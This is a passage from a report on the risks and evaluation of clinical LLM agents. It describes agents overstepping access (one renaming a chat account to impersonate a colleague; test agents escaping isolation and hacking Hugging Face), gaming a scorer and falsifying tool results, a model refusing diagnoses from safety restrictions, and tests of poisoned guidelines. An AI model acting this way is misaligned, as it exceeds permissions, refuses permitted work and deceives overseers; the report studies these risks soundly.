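One reason errors cluster is that a model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model kept the total correct through turn 15 in fewer than half of the trials. They then planted errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the more mistakes the models made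 at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this.

Models that reason before answering largely avoided the effect, so it probably matters less now than it did in 2025. But reasoning does not remove the problem of a false premise. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong turn, even in simple environments with no randomness. Agents that looked several moves ahead and compared the likely results recovered much more often.

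Kantor points out that agents running on the same model tend to fail in the same way. If the hospital adds a second agent to check the first, and both use a model that tends to overlook dates on blood results, the checker may miss the first agent's error. The r in the formula would then be lower for this error than the checker's general record suggests.

### Noticing an error without repairing it

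Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full and record where the error in each run began, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it. In the larger of their two collections of runs, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. Most errors began as a bad decision or an invented fact.

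In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, an agent had that evidence in its input and either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the lead agent noticed that the work was repeating and chose a different next step, but kept the belief that had caused the repetition.

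In the arithmetic, r should therefore count repaired errors, not alarms. If the arteritis system flags an odd ranking but runs it again with the same undated ESR, the error remains. Returning the agent to an earlier state often fails for the same reason. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, which the agent would have followed again.

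The findings can't be used to determine r for agents in general. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out those in which an agent recovered by correcting itself. Wang and colleagues also had no human annotations to check most of Claude's judgements against. Where humans had labelled the decisive mistake, the starting point Claude identified was within one step of their label in 59% of runs, although the two were not meant to mark exactly the same thing.

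### When the source itself is wrong

An agent can follow its instructions and still do harm if it relies on a bad document. Developers often give clinical models access to guidelines so that their answers draw on a more reliable source than memory. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether models could recognise a guideline that someone had tampered with.

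Researchers wrote 500 emergency and inpatient cases across 12 medical fields, each with a clinical question and an excerpt from a real guideline. For each case they also made a sham excerpt with one harmful or misleading change, such as a deleted drug warning, a wrong dose, an invented citation or an instruction to prefer that document. They showed 21 models both excerpts in random order, labelled as two tools, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models ranged from small open ones to large commercial ones and included three reasoning models.

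Across 10,500 choices, the models picked the sham 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did worst on the changes most likely to hurt a patient. They chose the sham 61.7% of the time when it lacked a drug warning, and about 54% to 55% of the time when it had a wrong dose or had lost information about allergies or contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment). They chose documents marked as out of date only 11.9% of the time. Omar and colleagues suggest that models can check dates and citation formats by their surface patterns, while detecting a missing warning takes clinical reasoning.

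The order of the excerpts mattered more than which model was choosing. Models picked the first excerpt 72.7% of the time, so they identified the authentic guideline in 82.3% of cases when it came first and in 36.7% when the sham came first. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two excerpts as equivalent. The most accurate model, DeepSeek Reasoner, was right 78.2% of the time overall but less than half the time on missing warnings and wrong doses.

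Despite the title, none of the models ran as an agent. Each answered a single prompt, with no working tools, no memory and no chance to check another source. A real agent might do better by searching further, or worse if it retrieved only the tampered document and had nothing to compare it with. Every case also included a tampered document, so 40.6% is not an estimate of how often clinical systems follow bad guidance in ordinary use. The models also predate the current generation. Still, the study shows that access to guidelines offers little protection if the model cannot tell a sound guideline from a tampered one.

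A damaged guideline also produces correlated errors. If someone deletes the warning about untreated infection from the hospital's steroid guideline, a doctor reading a chatbot's draft may know the warning anyway. But an agent that prepares steroid orders could repeat the omission for every patient until somebody corrects the guideline.

### Too much access and actions nobody can undo

The damage a mistake can do depends on the system's permissions. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited for 81 turns, reporting each time that no reply had come. It never restored the name. An agent with an ordinary account could still have written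 to the wrong person, but it could not have changed the company's user directory.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital's booking agent has write access to the whole hospital calendar. If it confuses two patients or two clinics, it can change appointments that had nothing to do with its task. Narrower access doesn't make an agent less likely to make a mistake, but it limits which appointments the mistake can affect.

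Some actions also leave no time for correction. An agent can cancel a mistaken booking, but not a steroid dose that a nurse has already given. Even a change that looks reversible may not be. Staff can restore a cancelled scan in seconds, but the patient may have permanently lost their sight during the delay. When counting r, a hospital should therefore leave out errors discovered only after the harm.

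Retries are also a problem because, as Wang and colleagues note, returning an agent to an earlier state does not undo what it has already done in other systems, and the agent may do it again. Conventional software can attach the same identifying key to each attempt so that the receiving system ignores duplicates, but an agent's model writes each request afresh and may word it differently. It might order 60 mg of prednisolone, lose its connection and then order three 20 mg tablets, which a check for identical requests would treat as a new order. The evidence for this problem is mostly about how the software works, since no action touched a shared or outside system in 92 of the 95 failed runs.

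### Goals met in the letter

A system can also fail by satisfying the wording of its goal in a way nobody intended. Better accuracy doesn't help, because every step may succeed. In one version, which developers call reward hacking, a model learns to earn a high score in training or testing without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case in which a program playing a boat-racing game repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing the race.

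Broad goals leave more room for unwelcome interpretations than bounded tasks do. There are few ways to misread "book this patient's scan", but a system told to "reduce the waiting list" might do so by closing referrals that lack a blood result. Long runs add to the risk because the software may summarize the earlier part of a run that outgrows the context window, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that such a summary can lose safety instructions. For example, a summary might leave out an instruction never to close a referral without a doctor's agreement because it had not been relevant for days, even if the system will soon need it.

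### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents pursued an unintended goal on a scale nobody had reported before. The company was running tens of thousands of them through ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but many of them found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

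The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided the work, gave one another assignments and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

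The test helped cause this. Its developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the message board they could produce the expected answer to any task. They then came to believe that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the effort did not raise their scores.

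The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few held back and one refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. Goals spread from agent to agent, much as the undated ESR did in the arteritis example. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

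OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until about a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In at least 96 of the transcripts METR studied, the agents had also falsified tool results. These were small tests, aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but they show that an agent's log is not always a reliable record of what it did.

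### Why the incident bears on catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. According to a long-standing argument, an AI system could cause such harm without a hostile purpose. Access, resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them even if its goal is trivial. In this incident, the original goal was to pass a test, and some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. The incident is evidence that capable agents can behave this way without anyone directing them to, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for days.

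OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including openly available ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought it might be the last such warning before something worse.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* sets out several less alarming readings before rejecting them as missing the point: OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, it may have built the test environment badly, and models have cheated on tests for years. The first has some merit, since METR thought it likely that OpenAI's usual filters against hacking would have blocked many of the actions. But filters and isolation limit what agents can accomplish, so weaknesses in them do not explain why hundreds of agents attempted something they recognised as out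 of bounds. The incident does not show that a catastrophe is likely, since it caused none and METR found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, but it does make it harder to argue that agents break known limits only in theory.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions and could remove confidential material. The investigators could not run the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they found that it sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably.

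### How far the incident applies to clinical products

The incident did not involve a clinical product and cannot be used to estimate how often one would behave like this. The agents had been given a hacking task, their safeguards had been reduced, and many were allowed to do an enormous amount of reasoning. A booking agent with access to one calendar does not have the same task or opportunities. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so a hospital cannot assume that only experimental models would behave this way. But those copies also ran without their usual hacking filters, and the public version might have behaved differently.

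Hospitals also have reason to care about the incident because they could be victims of a similar one. Forlini suggests that a future breach of this kind could hit a bank or a hospital. A hospital would face that risk even if it didn't use AI agents itself.

The most transferable finding concerns impossible tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up among the causes. Clinical work also has impossible targets. If a hospital tells its referral system to scan every urgent case on Monday, but has eleven urgent cases and four slots, the system cannot succeed honestly. It could report the shortage to a manager, or it could reclassify seven patients as routine, which would require only permission to edit the urgency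 codes, not hacking.

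## What tests show about clinical models and agents

Giving a model tools and more freedom lets its mistakes do more harm, so a hospital needs to know what it gains in return. Researchers have tested clinical models and agents on exam questions, simulated patients and simulated health records, with members of the public and, less often, in working clinics. Tools improved results greatly in some tests and hardly at all in others. Models that did very well alone did much worse when ordinary people used them.

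### Exam questions

The simplest test uses multiple-choice questions like those in medical licensing exams, and the best models now answer nearly all of them correctly. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol Low scored 96.86% on 1,273 such questions, according to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on US licensing questions, ahead of two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). In open-ended medical conversations, OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0% and the two products just over 60%.

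Other medical questions are much harder. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a suite of medical benchmarks. The models averaged 78% on MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions, 44% on medical calculations without a calculator, and about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. Those averages include many small models, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2, are no longer the best available. Mercor's *Best AI models for general practitioners* ranks models on Mercor's own benchmark of 100 primary-care reasoning tasks, with Muse Spark 1.3 first at 74.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 second at 73.7%. Newer models do not always score higher. On the MedScribe benchmark run by Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.9%, slightly below the older GPT-5.1 at 88.1%.

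A high exam score shows that a model knows a lot of medicine and can apply it when someone has already picked out the relevant facts. An exam question about arteritis would state the ESR and when the laboratory measured it. An agent has to find the value, notice that it is four months old and order a new test, and multiple-choice questions don't measure these skills.

### The same cases with and without an agent

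*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of a model with an agent. Its main agent was OpenManus, an open-source system that can browse the web, run code and edit files. OpenManus ran on Meta's Llama-4, and the study also tested Llama-4 alone, so the difference between their results shows roughly what the software around the model added.

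The researchers tested the original OpenManus and versions adapted to medicine. One version had instructions and worked examples that told it to act as a physician's assistant and not to invent facts. Another also encouraged it to use tools when it was unsure, and a third added a tool for reading medical images. For comparison, they tested the plain models GPT-4.1, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and MedGemma, and the commercial agent Manus.

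The tasks fell into three groups. In AgentClinic, the system plays the doctor while other models play the patient and supply test results, and it must name a diagnosis within 20 turns. The cases came from exam questions (214), hospital records (200) and picture-based puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (120). MedAgentsBench consists of 862 multiple-choice questions, chosen because fewer than half of a panel of models had answered them correctly. The last group was the biology and medicine part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. This part had 222 text-only questions and 58 with images.

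| Task | Llama-4 alone | Best OpenManus version | Tokens per case, alone and with agent | Seconds per case, alone and with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients, exam cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,576 and 168,957 | 32 and 69 |
| Simulated patients, hospital cases | 21.0% | 28.0% | 14,885 and 184,227 | 25 and 102 |
| Simulated patients, images shown at the start | 25.0% | 27.5% | 25,136 and 206,124 | 29 and 89 |
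| Simulated patients, images on request | 30.0% | 29.2% | 17,055 and 209,535 | 29 and 71 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 and 29,150 | 0.08 and 20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text | 5.0% | 8.6% | 1,061 and 14,837 | 7 and 11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, images | 10.3% | 15.5% | 2,129 and 20,022 | 5 and 13 |

The agent scored higher on six of the seven tasks, but only the gain on the hard multiple-choice questions was statistically significant. On those questions, GPT-4.1 scored 28.8% without tools, using 274 tokens per question, and the agent's lead over it was not significant. Manus scored 16.1%, below Llama-4 alone. The five-point gain on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam came from three more correct answers.

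The agent's extra cost was much clearer than its benefit. Suppliers usually charge for models by the token, and the agent used between 8 and 106 times as many tokens as Llama-4 alone. A minute's delay matters little in preparing a referral for next week, but it could matter in an emergency department. Allowing more reasoning steps did not reliably improve accuracy. When the researchers let OpenManus take between 1 and 20 steps on 20 pilot cases, accuracy peaked at five and seven.

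Some of the gain may have come from better instructions rather than tools. On the exam cases, the original OpenManus scored 48.1%, less than Llama-4 alone. The medical instructions raised this to 56.5%, and encouraging tool use raised it to 60.3%. Llama-4 alone had no worked examples, so the study does not show how well it would have done with similar help.

The researchers also checked the agent's reasoning and conversations for invented patient replies and for results of tests the agent never requested. The original OpenManus invented something in 208 of the 214 exam cases. A filter stopped many of the inventions, but at least one got through in 149 cases. In the version that used tools most, at least one got through in 77 cases. The paper's headline claim that safeguards dealt with 89.9% of inventions seems to combine the effects of the filter and the better instructions, since the filter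 alone caught about 83% of that version's inventions.

The paper labels the invented details that got through as affecting the diagnosis, meaning only that the agent treated them as fact when it spoke to the patient. Diagnoses in those cases were not significantly less accurate. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have missed the problem, although a doctor could still act on an invented blood result in the notes.

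### Tools that supply what the model lacks

Other studies have found much larger gains. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 tools for detecting genetic changes from images of tumour tissue, outlining structures on scans, and searching cancer databases and the medical literature. They tested the agent on 20 simulated cancer cases. GPT-4 scored 30.3% without the tools and 87.2% with them. The agent used suitable tools 87.5% of the time, reached correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases and cited guidelines accurately 75.5% of the time.

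Those last two figures measure how many of the expected answers the system supplied, according to the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, not the share of patients for whom it made the right decision. The review concludes that the study shows technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness. GPT-4 alone had no specialised tool for detecting a mutation from a tissue slide, so much of the gain probably came from information it would otherwise have lacked. *Precision oncology*, another review, calls this the only study to provide direct evidence for truly autonomous single agents in oncology, so that evidence rests on 20 cases.

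Agents also make far fewer mistakes in clinical calculations, such as risk scores, when given a calculator made for the task. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes a study by Goodell and colleagues in which agents built on LLaMA got 88% of answers wrong without these calculators and 16% wrong with them. For agents built on GPT, the share of wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8%. Using the calculators worked better than letting the agents look up information or write their own code. The review recommends that validated tools do the computing while the language model chooses the tool and explains the result.

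OpenManus relied heavily on web search, which mostly finds general medical knowledge that Llama-4 may already have had. The cancer tools and the calculators supplied facts about a particular patient or did a computation that the model did badly on its own. Access to laboratory results would therefore probably help the arteritis agent more than a web browser would, and it would also be easier to limit.

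### Acting in a simulated health record

Unlike the tests so far, *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to write orders in a patient's record. Two physicians wrote its 300 tasks for a simulated record system holding data from 100 real patients, with identifying details removed. One type of task, similar to the problem of the old ESR, asks for a patient's latest haemoglobin A1c, a measure of blood sugar, and tells the agent to order a new test if the result is more than a year old.

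The best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks in a single attempt. It succeeded on 85.33% of tasks that only required finding information, but on 54.00% of those that required an action. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 52.67% of the information tasks and 71.33% of the action tasks. A hospital that chose a model by how well it finds information could get one that is worse at placing orders. The graders checked whether each order was correctly written, but the software never carried it out.

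These models are now old, and most of the tasks took only a few steps. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 longer tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. A task might require an agent to read years of records, decide on a treatment, place the orders and write a note. The tasks took 27 tool calls on average. This time the software carried out the orders, and the graders checked the record afterwards.

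GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best open model, completed 18.7%. Each task had about seven checkpoints, and an agent had to pass all of them. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of the tasks. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so they probably understate what the best current models can do.

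Each model attempted every task three times. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three runs and 57% at least once. If it had had the same 46.3% chance of success on every task, these figures would have been about 10% and 85%. The model could therefore do some tasks reliably and could not do many others, but on nearly three in ten its results varied from run to run. A hospital that saw it succeed once on such a task could easily overestimate its reliability.

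GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left out a dose, a plan for monitoring the patient or a safety warning. In most failures to act, the agent wrote the right action in its note but never placed the order. In the arteritis case, the agent would write "urgent ultrasound requested" in the note but book nothing in the calendar, so a doctor reviewing only the note would see nothing wrong.

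Researchers can use simulated records to test whether an agent finds the right data and leaves the record in the right state, and they can repeat a run without risk to anyone. But the tasks in these two benchmarks came with written instructions, and the results do not show how an agent responds when a patient calls back with new symptoms, or whether anyone's health improves.

### When members of the public use a model

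*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a medical scenario as if it were happening at home, listed the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

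When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and did about as well at choosing what to do.

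Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but only 34% of their suggestions were correct, and users were not much better at picking out the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

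Neither exam questions nor simulated users reliably predicted how well people did when using the models. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on exam questions, while people using them scored below 20% on the matching scenarios. When language models replaced the human participants, scores rose and correlated only weakly with the human results. AgentClinic also uses a language model as the patient, so its results are weaker evidence about real consultations.

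The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone reading about one. The three models are well behind current ones. Newer models may generate better questions, but their exam scores can't show whether they do.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested an agent that helps real patients prepare for a medical appointment. From November 2025 to May 2026, the trial assigned people in the United States, through the Google Health app, to one of two versions of the agent or to a chatbot with minimal instructions. The two agent versions performed similarly, so the researchers combined their results. Because the control group also had a language model, the trial tested what the structure around a model adds. It measured how well people prepared, not whether they got better care.

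### Shadow use and working clinics

A system in shadow mode runs on real patients' data, but nobody treating them sees its output. Without exposing anyone to its advice, staff can learn how often it would have raised an alarm and for which patients, but not how clinicians would respond. Shadow mode suits an LLM better than an agent, because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the previous one. If the arteritis agent's booking never reaches the calendar, someone has to simulate the calendar's reply, and the rest of the test then relies partly on simulated data.

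*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that combined shadow use with a randomised comparison at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sent a clinician's notes to GPT-4o at key points in a visit. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could open, or red for a pop-up the clinician had to acknowledge. The clinician made every decision, so in this report's terms AI Consult is an LLM that ordinary software calls automatically, not an agent.

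Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the rest, the tool ran in the background but its output was hidden. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

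In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls. The physicians rated written notes, which the tool prompted clinicians to complete, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

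Shadow mode also showed that, in the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved only slightly less often than clinicians who could not. The tool's effect grew after Penda added coaching, feedback on each clinician's record and colleagues who promoted the tool. The result therefore reflects both GPT-4o and the work of getting clinicians to use it, and another clinic that installed the same software without similar support might see much less benefit.

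Penda's safety reports contain no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but this cannot rule out rare harm. By a standard statistical rule, an event that never occurs in about 20,600 visits could still have a true rate as high as one in 6,900. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so that rate would mean about one case a week if every clinician used the tool. The calculation assumes that staff would have reported every case.

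Averages can also hide harmful advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a prospective study in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. But 7.8% of visits included a harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine or the omission of a critical possible diagnosis. Clinicians followed at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those visits, or about 4.6% of all visits. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result, but measuring only agreement with guidelines would have missed the risk.

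### Why a model's score does not carry over to an agent

In the OpenManus study, GPT-4.1 beat Llama-4 on the hard multiple-choice questions by 28.8% to 23.2%. But when acting as the doctor in the exam-based consultations, Llama-4 diagnosed 51.4% of cases correctly and GPT-4.1 only 1.4%. A hospital choosing between the two by their multiple-choice scores would have picked the model that did far worse in these consultations. GPT-4.1 also failed to give any diagnosis in more than 90% of the image cases, and Liu, Carrero and colleagues attribute its results to built-in safety restrictions. MedGemma, a model trained specifically for medicine, did not reach a diagnosis in any consultation.

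An agent's score also depends on its instructions, its tools, the number of steps it may take and what the software does when a tool fails. The calculator study shows that the right tool can take a system far beyond what its model achieves alone, and the original OpenManus shows that a poor design can make a system do worse than its model alone. Mercor says that the underlying model sets the upper limit on the quality of clinical reasoning. This may be true of the reasoning itself, though not of the system's score.

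Some researchers now test the system as a whole. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians, a clinical system called Doctorina and four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 simulated consultations in Polish. Its results apply to each complete setup, including the instructions, the orchestration and how the system is presented to the patient. The study calls for further tests in ordinary clinics, with repeated runs of the full system. By the same reasoning, a supplier that replaces the model or adds a tool has a new system, and the old score may no longer apply.

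### What researchers have built and what is missing

Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 papers on healthcare agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. They rated 29 functions in each agent as fully, partly or not implemented. A function counted as fully implemented only if the reviewed paper described and demonstrated it from end to end.

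| Function | Agents with full implementation |
|---|---|
| Several agents with distinct roles | 82% |
| Testing on a substantial benchmark or simulation | 80% |
| Use of outside knowledge, such as guidelines | 76% |
| Answering medical questions and supporting decisions | 57% |
| Clinical documentation and record analysis | 45% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 37% |
| Patient interaction and monitoring | 22% |
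| Treatment planning and prescribing | 20% |
| A person can approve or redirect the agent during a run | 12% |
| Safety guardrails and resistance to attack | 6% |
| Starting work when an outside event occurs | 6% |
| Recovery from errors | 4% |
| Detecting changes in data or patients over time | 0% |

The well-developed functions mostly involve finding and presenting information, while the missing ones are those a hospital would need before letting an agent act with little supervision. For example, if a laboratory changed the units it uses to report the ESR, hardly any of these agents could detect the change. The ratings measure what the papers demonstrated, not how well it worked, and commercial products may have safeguards that research prototypes lack. The review also stops in mid-2025, so it misses the newest agents.

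More recent reviews suggest that testing is still limited. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) covers the literature up to December 2025 and includes the 43 agent systems that met its criteria. Researchers had tested most of them in simulations or laboratories and had rarely measured safety or patients' health. In November 2026, Ardic still found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

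Approval gates are part of this gap. Only 12% of the agents that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed fully allowed a person to step in during a run. Most published results therefore come from agents working without a gate, and they cannot show how much a gate would have improved safety or slowed the work.

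## Which safeguards fit each category

A safeguard works only where someone or something can still catch the mistake. For an LLM, that is the text it writes. For an agent, it is the action, and for an agentic system, it is the whole run, including the tasks that agents hand to one another. An approval gate can stop an agent from ordering the wrong dose of steroids, but it doesn't help a doctor who copies a wrong sentence out of a chat window. If an agentic system takes hundreds of steps a day and each one needs approval, the people approving them would have too many to review properly.

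The measures in this table are cumulative. An agent also writes text, so it needs the checks for an LLM as well as its own. An agentic system needs all the measures in the table.

| Measure | LLM | AI agent | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Drafts based on the hospital's own past cases | Final state of a test record, including any orders | Whole runs, repeated many times |
| Sources | A link from each claim to the passage behind it | A note of where each instruction came from | The same note, kept through every handover between agents |
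| Human check | Someone reads the draft before using it | Someone approves certain classes of action | Someone takes over when set conditions occur |
| Access | Pasted text or a fixed set of documents | Only what the task requires (least privilege) | No agent passes on more access than it holds |
| Limits | Rarely needed | Caps on steps, spending and number of actions | Caps on the total for all agents together |
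| Correction | Discard the draft | An undo action for each reversible step | A tested way to stop, with staff ready to take over |
| Record | A label on text the model wrote | A log of every tool call | A log of the whole run, and incident reports |
| Person in charge | Whoever uses the draft | Whoever approves the action or sets the permissions | A named owner who can change or stop the system |

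### Checking what a language model writes

A hospital can check how well a model summarises its referral letters by running it on a few hundred old letters and counting how often a draft leaves out a symptom, such as pain on chewing, or adds one that the letter never mentioned. It can't learn this from the model's exam score. It needs to repeat the test when the supplier releases a new version. Li and colleagues cite an older prediction tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, as a warning. Hospitals adopted it widely before enough independent testing, and later studies found limited accuracy and frequent false alarms.

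Traceable sources let a reader check a claim without redoing the work. If the draft lists the ESR as normal, a link should open the laboratory report, where the reader can see the date. A list of references is weaker, because chatbots have invented references in medical writing and even a real reference may not support the claim. Links also help staff find the cause of an error. If the software never retrieved the right passage, the search needs fixing. If the model misreported the passage, its instructions may need changing. Neither fix helps when the guideline itself is wrong, so someone has to control which documents the software may search.

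Labelling a draft as AI-generated matters most once it leaves the chat window. Without a label, a colleague who finds "arteritis unlikely" in the notes next month may take it for a doctor's opinion. California requires a disclosure on AI-generated messages to patients. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), an online guide for academic medical centres, points out that disclosure is straightforward when a clinician has approved the message and harder when an agent sends it without anyone reading it first.

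The last check is for someone to read the draft before using it. People may not do this reliably, but short drafts with the source beside each claim make it feasible.

### Checking what an agent does

An agent's final message can be misleading. In the PhysicianBench tests, for example, agents often recorded orders they had never placed. Checking each tool call is better, because ordinary software can compare the call with written rules before carrying it out.

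*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) sets out such rules as program code. The software allows each request, refuses it or sends it to a person. It first checks that the agent's credentials are valid, that the tool and class of action are on its list, that any outgoing data has an approved destination, and that the task is within budget. If every check passes, a reversible action below a set value goes ahead, while an irreversible or more valuable one waits for approval.

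The rules are stricter when the instruction came from a document the agent has read, because attackers can hide instructions in documents. The software then refuses anything irreversible, and even a request to read data goes to a person. These rules are hard to apply in medicine, where a doctor may legitimately use a referral letter to ask a hospital to start prednisolone today. Because that request arrives in a document, the stricter rules apply to it. A hospital would have to put the agent's task in its own standing instructions and treat the letter only as evidence about the patient.

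Least privilege limits how much an agent's mistake can affect. For health records, *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends SMART on FHIR, a standard that can restrict software to certain types of data, for certain patients, during a set period. The arteritis agent could then read only one patient's laboratory results, and only during one session. Suppliers often request broader access because it makes installation simpler, so the guide advises hospitals to negotiate the minimum before they buy. Hospitals also need to consider an agent's tools together. A tool that opens files and a tool that sends email are each harmless alone, but an agent with both can send patient records out of the hospital.

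Whether an agent needs human approval should depend on the type of action. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* lets an agent read records without approval but requires a clinician to sign off on every draft message to a patient and approve every clinical order or change to the medication list. Human approval is optional for low-risk prior authorizations. The guide calls these tiers illustrative, and making approval optional for prior authorizations is hard to reconcile with its own reasoning. It accepts review after the fact only where staff can readily reverse the action, yet it warns that a mistaken authorization request is already in an outside system before anyone reviews it.

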